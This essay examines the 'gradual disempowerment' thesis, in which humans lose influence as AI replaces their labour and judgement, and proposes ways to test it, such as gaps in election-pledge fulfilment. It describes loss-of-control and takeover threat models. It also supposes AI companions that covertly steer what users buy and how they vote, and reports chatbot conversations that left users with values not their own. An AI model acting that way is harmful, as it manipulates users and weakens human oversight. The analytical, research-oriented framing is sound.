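# Testing gradual disempowerment by measuring human influence

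## The claim that people could slowly lose control, and why it is hard to test

Gradual disempowerment is the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgement, without a sudden takeover. Human influence means how much outcomes depend on people's choices, whatever those choices are. Most earlier writing about catastrophic risk from AI describes an AI system that deceives its makers and then seizes control. In the gradual version, companies and ministries hand work to machines, usually because the machines do it better or more cheaply, and after enough of these decisions people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

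The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a paper that Jan Kulveit and five co-authors released in January 2025 and presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI could cause an effectively irreversible loss of human influence without any jump in capabilities or plotting among AI systems. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen rated this among the smarter arguments he had seen, then asked when humans were ever in control. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* suggested that it may be the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

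### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case like this:

1. People live within large systems, such as markets and governments, which respond to human action and shape the human future. At present these systems give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things hold the systems to human wants. People act on them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so whoever runs them has a reason to look after people.
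3. If AI supplies the labour and the thought, both of these holds weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures elsewhere more likely.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up disempowered, possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe.

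The paper calls a system, such as an economy or a state, *aligned* to the degree that it satisfies human preferences. (In most AI research, the word describes a single model that does what its designers intend.) The paper does not judge whether present institutions are ethical or just (footnote 1), so an economy that supplies cruel things is aligned if people want those things. People are *disempowered* when they are unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

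These definitions measure different things. A population could get everything it wants from an administration that it can neither instruct nor replace. That administration would be perfectly aligned, but the people under it would have no influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect alignment and influence to fall together, because once people cannot affect a system, little keeps its results close to what they want. But this prediction about how institutions behave could be wrong, and people could still lose their influence.

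The argument rests mostly on dependence, the degree to which an institution needs human work, taxes, soldiers or consent to function. Dependence is easier to overlook than elections or shopping because no modern society has ever gone without it.

In the economy, firms pay wages because they need workers. Most people's spending comes from wages, and firms decide what to make based on that spending. If a firm replaces its workers, they lose their wages and, with them, some of their say as customers over what is produced. So the deliberate kind of influence partly depends on the kind that comes from being needed.

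A similar argument applies to the state. The plain-language summary of *Position* describes a government that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits. Such a government has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented, since it no longer depends on their work for revenue. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies, so competition favored them.

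Culture has also depended on people, because for most of history songs, creeds and habits of speech could spread only from person to person. Those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, perform, recommend and keep people company, so culture can spread through them whether or not it benefits its human audience.

It is unclear how much people would lose just because states stopped depending on them. States already support many people whose labour they do not need, especially pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most have working relatives who would object if the payments stopped, so they are an imperfect example of people whom nobody needs. Duvenaud's account of history may also be wrong. If rights came mainly from moral persuasion, and law and habit now sustain them, they could long outlast the need for workers and soldiers.

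Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice they were losing control and still fail to stop it, because the systems they would use to push back influence one another. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that gain from replacing workers also gain from changing the policy and public opinion about it, and the gains from each success help fund the next attempt. Leaders who resist this pressure lose power to those who give in. The paper concludes that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough, since even a perfectly obedient system would be working for a firm or ministry under the same pressure.

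Other critics accept the pressures but expect a different outcome. One possibility is power concentration, a shift of influence from many people to a few people rather than from people to AI systems. At first glance, cheap machine labour seems to benefit whoever owns the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, estimates that the outcomes that the paper warns of are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also objects that the paper seems to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. This objection concerns whether the loss of control would matter, not whether it would happen.

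### Rich and powerless, or simply poor

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people are prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot meet their basic needs.

People can direct a smaller share of the economy and still be richer than before. Suppose that an economy produces 100 units a year and that human choices direct 90 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and the human share falls from 90 per cent to 18. People now direct 180 units, so they are twice as rich as before, but the other 82 per cent of the economy consists of AI-run firms trading with one another. If the human share falls to 1 per cent instead, people direct only 10 units, a ninth of what they started with, and must bid for land and energy against buyers with about a hundred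 times their money. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this could lead to extinction because human flourishing takes up a substantial amount of the world's resources.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, counts it as a catastrophe in its own right if people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, even if they stay numerous and well off. It calls this permanent disempowerment only if people have lost that influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Even then, they could keep formal authority, the recognised right to make or approve a decision, with parliament still sitting and ministers still signing documents.

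This makes relative disempowerment hard to detect. Income, life expectancy and reported happiness could all be rising while it happened, so governments would not see it in the figures they watch most closely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small decreases in human control might escape notice until commanders had already given their authority away. No formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and the paper calls for one. It also adopts research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues, including distinguishing useful assistance from harmful displacement and finding the thresholds past which human influence is critically compromised. Both require a way to measure influence, and the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose are a first attempt.

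### What would count as evidence against it

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "This bridge will carry ten tonnes" is falsifiable because anyone with a ten-tonne lorry can test it. No number of safe crossings would contradict "Something will go wrong with this bridge one day", so that claim is unfalsifiable. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but evidence cannot help anyone decide whether to believe it, and a person who holds it with great confidence should explain where that confidence came from.

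Critics often call arguments about AI catastrophe unfalsifiable. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this charge against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. It argues that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about the systems that come before them. Mechanize is an AI company with an obvious interest in the matter, and its essay is about sudden disaster, but the standard is still reasonable to apply to gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment meets that standard better in one respect, because a slow process should produce early signs, but it is hard to say what those signs would look like.

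Testing the claim that AI is making society's values worse requires a standard for judging values, and people disagree about that standard. Two people can accept the same figures on falling religious attendance and still disagree about whether they show decline or progress. More data will not settle their disagreement, because it is about which values are better.

The standard can also change while the researcher is using it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of crisis-management technology, draws on research into technomoral change, the way technology and values shape each other over time. A new technology can leave people unsure how to judge a situation, start an open argument, or become routine with hardly any public debate. The study's example is autonomous systems that never tire. Institutions that use them may come to expect continuous preparedness and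 to value anticipatory protection too highly by their earlier standards. Once the new expectation is established, the people who hold it will think their predecessors were careless, not that they themselves over-value protection.

A survey about whether values have improved mostly reveals the respondents' own values. People judge by the values they hold, so they tend to rate their own above those of their grandparents and grandchildren. Any change can be judged as decline or progress depending on who is asked, so such a survey can't test whether values have improved.

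One way out is to use a standard that does not depend on the judge's own tastes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI and institutions together, concedes that guarding against harmful value drift requires a stance on which values are "better". It then turns to theories that do not specify the better values, but define improvement from the point of view of the person who holds the new value, or of that person's moral community. This works fairly well when people can remember the old value and weigh it against the new one, but less well when the technology under suspicion has also shaped the people doing the weighing.

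Another way is to set aside value content, which is what people or institutions aim at or approve of, and ask how far they can bring it about. Suppose that a town votes to close its library and open a casino, and gets both. Its value content has changed, but its influence is intact. In another town, people vote to keep the library, but it closes anyway because a budgeting system that no official knows how to overrule has cut off the money. That town has lost influence even though its value content is the same. A researcher can distinguish the two cases without judging whether a library is better than a casino.

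The separation is harder to maintain for humanity as a whole, which holds no votes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions interacting through culture and markets. The paper therefore describes control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset goals, and counts damage to humanity's ability either to set goals or to achieve them as a loss of control. Under this definition, the formation of values matters again. The researcher asks who or what is shaping people's values and whether people can still change course, but not whether the resulting values are good.

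### AI companionship, described twice

Suppose that in twenty years a third of adults name an AI companion as the one they confide in most.

A critic might say that people's values have changed, and that they now prefer company that asks nothing of them, put less into friendship and marriage, and have lost patience with the friction of other people. A defender might reply that many of these adults used to confide in nobody, and that loneliness and bad marriages were never noble. The two could agree on every statistic about marriage rates and hours of conversation, and it is hard to name a finding that would make either give in. By the time they have this argument, many adults will have grown up with AI companions and may find it quaint.

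The same facts raise other questions when described as a change in who controls what. Who decided how the companion tends to answer when a user asks about an election or a quarrel with a sister? Can the user change that, or move to a rival service without losing years of shared history? If users hate an overnight change to the companion's character, does the company reverse it? If the company adjusts a hidden setting to favour a product, do a few million people start buying it?

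These questions can be answered, and the answers could go either way. If users set the terms, leave when they like and get bad changes reversed, then mass AI companionship is not a loss of human influence, even if it looks sad to an outsider. If hidden settings change what users buy and how they vote, and complaints have no effect, then influence has moved to whoever or whatever controls the settings, even if every user is delighted. This is concentration of power if a handful of executives control the settings, but it is much closer to the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe if the settings come from an automated process that no person directs.

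*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment patterns in real conversations with chatbots. It describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as related to what happens in a single chat, but more permanent, structural and pervasive. It also describes how one could lead to the other. People working with AI might produce work whose values differ systematically from those in the work of people alone, and these mixed teams might win anyway because they are faster. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from what people value without anyone having chosen it. A researcher could compare the work of the two kinds of team without judging whose values are better.

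Measuring influence still requires judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that any assessment of lost influence involves normative choices about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. For example, somebody has to decide that an AI companion's influence over votes matters more than its influence over ringtones. The critic and the defender of AI companions could probably agree on that before seeing any results, though they could not agree on whether the companions have made people worse.

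## The case for testing the claim by human influence

People with opposed values can still agree on who made a decision. Suppose a country legalises assisted dying. A bishop and a secular doctor may never agree on whether the country is better for it, but they can both check whether parliament passed the law, whether ministers could have stopped it and whether the next parliament can repeal it. If nobody had voted and hospitals had followed a default that a software supplier changed, they could both establish that too.

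Records also don't change over time the way memories do. Suppose a benefits office counts how many refused claimants appealed in 2026 and how many of them won. If it counts again by the same rule in 2036, it can compare the results with the original 2026 figures, even if nobody in the office remembers appeals making much difference.

The rule has to stay the same, and some people will have strong reasons to change it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, David Duvenaud gave the example of a test of whether humans receive more than 10 per cent of GDP. Hybrids of human and AI might win the right to count as human, and the figure would then stay above 10 per cent while most of the money went to machines. So whoever keeps the record needs to write down at the start who counts as a person.

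Most importantly, a claim about influence can turn out to be false. For example, someone might predict that the share of successful appeals will fall as AI spreads, and it could rise instead.

### Having a say and getting what you want

The original paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), makes testing harder than necessary because it conflates human influence with the satisfaction of human preferences. In the January 2025 version, the first five of its six claims are about how well institutions satisfy human preferences and why that might change. Only the sixth is about whether people can command resources or influence outcomes. Its section on measurement is titled "Estimating Human Disempowerment", but the difficulty it describes is the lack of an outside reference point for how well a system satisfies people.

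They do recognise that people's influence and satisfaction can change in opposite directions. They doubt, for example, that citizens who gained influence through direct democracy would be more satisfied in the long run, since the state would be more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

One way to separate the two is to ask what would have happened if people had chosen differently. A town that would have kept its library however it voted has a library, but no say over it. This gives four combinations, shown here with pensions:

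| | People get what they want | People do not get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| **People have a say** | Voters choose a pension scheme and it pays out | Voters choose a pension scheme and it goes bankrupt |
| **People have no say** | An automated treasury runs a good scheme that no vote can alter | An automated treasury cuts pensions and no vote can restore them |

The bankrupt scheme is a disaster, but it isn't disempowerment, because the voters who made the mistake can elect someone to fix it. The disputed case is the good scheme that no vote can alter. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Duvenaud compares them to a turkey that takes each meal as evidence of the farmer's goodwill. A survey of how content pensioners are would give the same result for both schemes that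 pay out, so a researcher could not use it to find out which country's voters had any control.

Satisfaction can even be higher when people risk losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that they could leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to actions that didn't reflect their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". The study is about individuals, and mostly about the potential for harm, so it can't show what is happening to societies. It is still a good reason not to use approval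 as a measure of influence.

A mathematical paper on a single person and an AI adviser runs into the same problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment at time $t$ as

$$Dis_t = V^{alone}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V^{beh}_t].$$

The first term is what the person could have attained at the start with no adviser. The second is what they can expect to attain with the adviser, given how they now behave. Both use $u_0$, the goals the person began with. The paper covers people who keep their goals but are less able to act on them, and leaves changes in the goals themselves to future work. This is close to the distinction between influence and value content. However, a credit for benevolent advisers lowers the index, so a person whose adviser kindly arranges everything could get a good score while being able to secure very little alone. The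 paper also tracks what people can still secure by their own choices, which is closer to influence than the index is.

### Four links that can fail separately

With satisfied wants set apart, the claim of gradual disempowerment breaks into four links:

1. Institutions come to depend less on people.
2. People lose influence as a result.
3. Outcomes move away from what people want.
4. People cannot undo the loss.

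Someone can find every link plausible and still doubt the whole chain. To use invented numbers, suppose they give the four links probabilities of 80, 60, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier links hold. The probability that all four hold is then about 17 per cent. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of influence would be bad even for contented people doesn't need the third link. Leaving it out raises the probability to 24 per cent, if permanence is equally likely whether or not the third link holds.

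**Dependence.** Kulveit and colleagues start from an economy that still depends on people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Evidence against the first link would be that AI became able to do most paid work and institutions still needed people as much as before, with wages, taxes on wages and staff numbers all holding up for a decade or so. Stable wages are much weaker evidence while AI still cannot do the work. Institutions could go on needing people if AI made workers more productive instead of replacing them, which Duvenaud complains most economists assume in their models. If the economists are right, gradual disempowerment would not begin.

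The argument depends on the claim that people lose influence as they are needed less. The strongest refutation would therefore be a group of countries where dependence on people fell for years while their influence held steady. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, treats the claim as close to certain. It predicts that once AI drives growth, governments "will become far less responsive to citizens' needs", and cites as evidence rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. It doesn't say when the change will happen or how large it will be, so it is hard to say what would prove the prediction wrong.

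Kulveit and colleagues offer a more useful case, arguing that the need for educated workers was a substantial reason why autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations. If the need for workers also keeps those democracies going, voters there should lose influence as the need disappears. If voters keep their influence, that would be evidence against the second link. So would an equally fast fall in influence in countries where dependence had not changed, because something else would then be the more likely cause.

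**Outcomes.** People might lose influence and still get what they want. The evidence for this would be decades in which people had less influence but still got what they had earlier said they wanted. Researchers would need to record those wants in advance, since people can adjust their wishes to whatever they are given. A few comfortable years would not be enough. Duvenaud told Wiblin that things might be "kind of OK" for a long period, and that he expects trouble later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land, power or some other basic resource runs short. If land or energy became scarce and people without influence still kept their share, that would be evidence against the third link, the claim that people who lose influence stop getting what they want.

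**Permanence.** Nobody can observe that a loss will last forever, but some definitions of gradual disempowerment require it to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) defines it as a "permanent loss of human agency". In its account, institutions come to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more to machines, people lose the skill to challenge the machines, and the arrangement becomes permanent. Each of these steps could happen, but under this definition a researcher who found a large loss of influence in 2035 could not call it gradual disempowerment without also proving that the loss would never end.

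*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, distinguishes how much influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss. $H_{agency}(t)$, between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. $Q_{agency}$ is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss, given that some hazardous AI-driven process is under way. A country that has delegated most decisions to machines but still trains officials and can cancel every contract might have an $H$ of 0.3 and a $Q$ of 0.95. A neighbour that still makes most decisions itself but has just closed its last training college might have an $H$ of 0.8 and a $Q$ of 0.5. These figures are illustrative, because the paper offers no calibrated scale. According to the paper, neither a low $H$ nor a low $Q$ shows that people have already lost their influence for good.

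Researchers can measure how hard it is to return automated decisions to people. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes how a government that automates its administration may lose the staff who understood the work, making it increasingly costly to change course even when the system performs badly or the public changes its mind. If an agency took its decisions back after fifteen years, at a bearable cost, and kept them, that would be good evidence that the loss of human influence isn't permanent. Failure to take them back by some date is weaker evidence that the loss is permanent, since the agency might manage it later or might not have tried.

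### One prediction in full

The link between dependence and influence deserves the most careful test. Election pledges offer one way to do it.

Political scientists have long checked which manifesto pledges are fulfilled. This method can measure voters' influence by comparing how often the winners' and losers' pledges are fulfilled, counting only pledges that only one of the main parties made. If 60 per cent of the winners' pledges are fulfilled and 30 per cent of the losers', the gap is 30 percentage points. An administration that did the same things whoever won would produce a gap close to zero, even if voters liked everything it did. The gap does not depend on whether the pledges are wise.

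This prediction about the pledge gap concerns the 38 countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2025. It applies to those where the share of government revenue from taxes on wages, including social security contributions, is at least a third lower in 2031–2035 than in 2016–2020. The prediction is that the average pledge gap in these countries will be at least a third smaller for governments elected from 2031 to 2035 than for those elected from 2011 to 2020. Researchers will score the result on 31 December 2040.

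For example, if wage taxes used to supply 48 per cent of a country's revenue, the country qualifies once they supply 32 per cent or less. If the average gap across the qualifying countries used to be 30 points, the prediction succeeds if the gap is now 20 points or less. It fails if at least eight countries qualify and their average gap is still 27 points or more. A gap between 20 and 27 points is inconclusive. If fewer than eight countries qualify, dependence has not fallen far enough to test the prediction, though that would count against the first link if AI could do most paid work by then. The researchers should also check the countries that did not qualify, because if the gap shrank by as much there, the loss of wage taxes probably wasn't the reason.

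Other people might choose different thresholds, but it matters more that they choose them before seeing the data. The measure could also miss a loss of influence if parties stopped promising anything that the administration would refuse to do. The gap could then hold steady while voters had fewer policies to choose from. Counting the distinct pledges parties make would help to detect this. A smaller gap would show that voters had lost influence, but not whether it had gone to AI systems or to a few rich people who own them.

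### How a loose version escapes

Now take a looser prediction: "As AI takes over more work, governments will gradually stop answering to their people."

A believer in gradual disempowerment can explain any change in the pledge gap. Suppose that by 2040 wage taxes have collapsed. If the gap is still 30 points, the believer can say that this is an early stage. If it has grown to 36, they can say that AI advisers are making politicians more effective for now, which Duvenaud does expect in the short run. If it has shrunk to 18, they can count that as confirmation. They can give the same replies again in 2050.

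Any of these replies could be true. Duvenaud said on 80,000 Hours that in many of the worlds where people are disempowered, it would be hard to tell "until the day". But if a steady gap is no evidence against the claim because the signs come late, then a shrinking gap in 2040 would not be much evidence for it either.

Stating the delay in advance avoids this problem. Perhaps 2040 is too early. If democracy took two generations to grow in South Korea, it might take as long to decay, and someone who thinks so could name 2080 instead. That would be a good prediction but a weak basis for confidence today, because nobody could check it for half a century.

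Critics can evade evidence just as easily. When the gap shrinks, they can always find something to blame, such as polarisation, public debt or an ageing population. They too should have to say beforehand what result would change their minds.

### The index that has not appeared

Several people have asked for this kind of work. Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods such as time-series forecasting or long-running studies might detect a loss of control before its worst effects arrive. Some broadly sympathetic early readers of the original paper wanted more concrete scenarios and more definite empirical claims.

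The most direct response is the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud described it in August 2025 as a project of Kulveit, Deger Turan and others, and said he was not doing much of the work. Turan also co-authored the original paper and, according to Duvenaud, is chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The project aims to turn the claim into concrete questions to which experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, can assign probabilities. Duvenaud said that anyone who disagrees with the claim currently has to write a paper or go on a podcast.

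No version of the index seems to have been published. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, none of them about gradual disempowerment. They covered the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence in 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States.

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* shows what a finished index of human influence might look like. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose 39 indicators in six areas, and forecasters estimate how likely each threat is. One Bright Line Watch question is whether two or more losing major-party candidates for governor or senator in competitive races will refuse to concede. It specifies a number, a group of people and a set of elections, which leaves little room to argue afterwards about what it meant. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the index does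 a good job of not counting support for somebody's preferred policies as part of democracy. An index of human influence would also need to keep policy preferences out of what it measures.

Other attempts are less complete. *Tracking AI Influence*, an independent website, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. These are useful, but AI can do more without people having less say, so human influence needs its own measure. The prediction market Manifold has hosted the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which comes from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts in the study found it to be one of the most informative questions about catastrophic risk. Traders on Manifold have put the chance at 34 per cent, but how alarming that is depends almost entirely on what counts as administrative disempowerment.

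Duvenaud's own attempt at an indicator shows why the index is taking time. He suggested that a steep fall in sexually transmitted diseases might be a sign of disempowerment, because it could mean people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another. But he noted that it could equally reflect better public health, or that people might have wonderful relationships in virtual reality. He thinks the underlying obstacle is defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. This is less of a problem for elections, because parties publish their plans and voters choose between them. Culture has no equivalent, so it is much less clear what a researcher would count there.

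## The objection that humanity never controlled its future

To show that people have lost influence, a researcher has to compare their present influence with an earlier baseline. Some critics doubt that a meaningful baseline exists because they think people never controlled where their societies were going.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argues from history that humanity never controlled its future. Over the last ten thousand years, nobody decided that settled farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow, or that slavery would become common. Nobody seems to have chosen industrial society either, or to have understood it as it arrived.

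This can happen even though people make choices all the time. Suppose ten bands of hunters share a valley and one takes up farming. Farming is harder work, but it feeds more people from the same land, so the farmers multiply and spread. The other bands must start farming too or lose their hunting grounds. After a few centuries the valley is full of farms, even if all ten bands would have preferred to go on hunting. Garfinkel concludes that no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or culture drifts at random. He allows for exceptions such as the early Christians, whose influence lasted. But he guesses that without technological and economic change, societies would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000.

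This objection poses a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence because machines will outcompete them in almost every role. If competition has always decided the future, AI would change who competes without taking away any control people had.

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He borrows a comparison with the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, so much of the design results from which boats survive the sea. But Lee also thinks people can nudge technology, as gentle pushes can turn a supertanker. If nudges work, people have some influence, and researchers can ask whether nudges work better or worse than they used to.

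### Three clearer worries

Garfinkel doesn't dismiss the fears about AI. He suggests replacing "losing control of our future" with three claims about what could happen if the transition to AI goes badly:

- Even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- People will be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity will miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating well and making some of its choices permanent.

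All three could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bombs.

He also uses the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated life. The people in the pods may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, since neither group had much, but they have far less control over their own lives.

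Researchers could use a measure of influence to test the claim about people's own lives. They can check whether people are able to leave an employer, overturn an official decision or get a law changed, and compare the results with those from the 2020s. Garfinkel's wording covers even the most powerful people, so researchers would need to study presidents and billionaires as well as ordinary citizens.

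Testing the claim about dissatisfaction needs a different measure, one that records what people want and whether they get it. The missed chance is even harder to measure because humanity has never had that kind of control, so there is no earlier level to compare with.

Some people who worry about AI accept this, but say that humanity would lose its *potential* for control. People might eventually learn to steer their civilisation, and a bad transition to AI would permanently end that possibility. This may be the most important version of the worry. Nobody can observe a potential directly, but past successes are some evidence that it exists. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of the ozone layer, which gradually began to recover after people detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. This came fairly close to 7.8 billion people collectively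 controlling something, which Lee calls absurd to imagine. If governments became less able to reach and enforce such agreements as they relied more on AI, that would suggest the potential was shrinking.

### A loss does not require full control

People can lose influence even if they never had full control. A tenant who has never been able to set the rent can still lose the right to appeal against an increase. A researcher can establish that loss by comparing what the tenant could do before with what the tenant can do now, without showing that tenants ever controlled the housing market.

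The choice of baseline still matters. The index in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* always compares a person's present prospects with what that person could have attained alone at the start. The paper lists as a limitation that skills fade when people stop using them. Suppose someone could score 70 alone in 2026, and in 2036 scores 75 with an AI adviser but would score only 40 without it. Comparing 75 with 70 shows a small gain but misses the new dependence. Comparing 75 with 40 would make the adviser look more helpful the more the person's skills decayed. Recording all three scores is safer.

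### Could a majority switch off a data centre?

A commenter on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) objected that "disempowerment" implies that people now have control they could lose, and that nobody had defined that control.

The reader gave the example of a democracy in which most citizens want a company to turn off a data centre and stop running an AI model. They cannot reliably make this happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. Even a much larger majority could not reliably do so, and certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, so the reader doubted that AI had much to do with the problem.

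Another reader thought a large majority could usually succeed if it cared enough. Voters would press Congress, Congress would pass a law, and the president would probably be on the same side. A majority might fail if it left out the powerful, but the problem would then be inequality among humans rather than a loss for humanity as a whole. The first reader answered that the powerful often don't share the majority's preferences, and that their power could pass to AI quite quickly. Another reply was that AI is relevant, since older technologies such as algorithmic trading and marketing already help turn money into influence.

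The legal obstacles do not show that people lack influence, because people wrote the laws and can amend them. A more useful measure of influence is how large a majority has to be and how long it has to hold together. Suppose that in 2026, 60 per cent of voters could close a data centre within four years, but by 2040 it took 80 per cent and fifteen years. People would have lost influence, even though no majority ever had immediate control.

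American politics may soon provide real cases. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes data centres as the flashpoint for AI in the 2026 elections and presents the dispute as a contest over whether democratic institutions or the owners of AI infrastructure will exercise power. Recording which local campaigns stopped a project, and how long they took, would provide a modest baseline.

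### How far policy follows public opinion

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure influence across many issues. Earlier research had found that US federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. But this does not prove that the majority had influence, because the policies of a government that listened only to the rich would still often match majority opinion if most people wanted the same things as the rich.

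Gilens and Page therefore tried to separate the groups. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded which side the major interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years.

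The support of average citizens predicted policy fairly well on its own, but it predicted almost nothing once the model also included the elite and the interest groups. Going from the lowest to the highest support among the elite raised the chance of adoption by about 76 percentage points. The same increase among average citizens raised it by about 3, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The results also bear on the data centre example, because when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time.

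Critics think these results understate the influence of average citizens. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, points out that wealthy and average Americans have highly correlated preferences, and argues that the method tends to miss much of the average citizen's influence. If two groups nearly always want the same thing, only their few disagreements can show which group the government is following. J. Alexander Branham, then a doctoral candidate, found that such disagreements were very rare and that the winner was "basically a coin flip", according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* (2016). That could mean that the rich and the middle class have equal influence, but a government that ignored both could produce the same result.

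Gilens and Page have defended their central finding, and Gilens published a reply to Bashir in 2016. The argument continues. A 2026 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*, discusses a reanalysis that concludes the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!"

Even if Gilens and Page are right, their figure for average citizens is a poor baseline for gradual disempowerment, because an influence of 3 points has almost no room to fall. The estimate also has a standard error of about 8 points, which is roughly the error expected from chance. If a study in 2040 were equally precise, the figure would have to drop by about 22 points, seven times its starting value, before researchers could rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. They could detect a fall in the elite's influence from 76 points to 50, which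 would bear on Garfinkel's claim about the most powerful people. For ordinary voters, the gap between the fulfilled pledges of election winners and losers should work better, provided that it starts well above zero.

### If people still own the machines

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that researchers can measure influence, but denies that humanity as a whole would lose any. If AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but they still own the companies and data centres, so all the income goes to them. AI systems might come to earn wages, but companies can add computing power quickly, so competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

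Davidson expects owners to keep their cultural and political influence too. Artists and media companies would still have to please them as customers, and AI systems would look after their investments. He accepts that most people could lose a great deal, possibly without anyone deliberately seizing power. But he doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He considers this outcome a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

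An imaginary economy of ten people shows why the difference matters. Each person's share of spending stands for their influence. Wages make up 60 of every 100 units of income, or 6 for each person. Capital brings in the other 40, of which one rich owner receives 38.2 and the other nine people 0.2 each. AI then replaces all human labour. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the argument that everyone would then have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same rate of return. Each person's share of the capital would stay the same, but capital would now bring in all the income.

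The table compares this with a case in which AI systems direct half of all spending and every person's share is halved.

| Share of spending (per cent) | Before AI | Power concentration | Shift to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich owner | 44.2 | 95.5 | 22.1 |
| Each of the other nine people | 6.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| AI systems | 0 | 0 | 50 |
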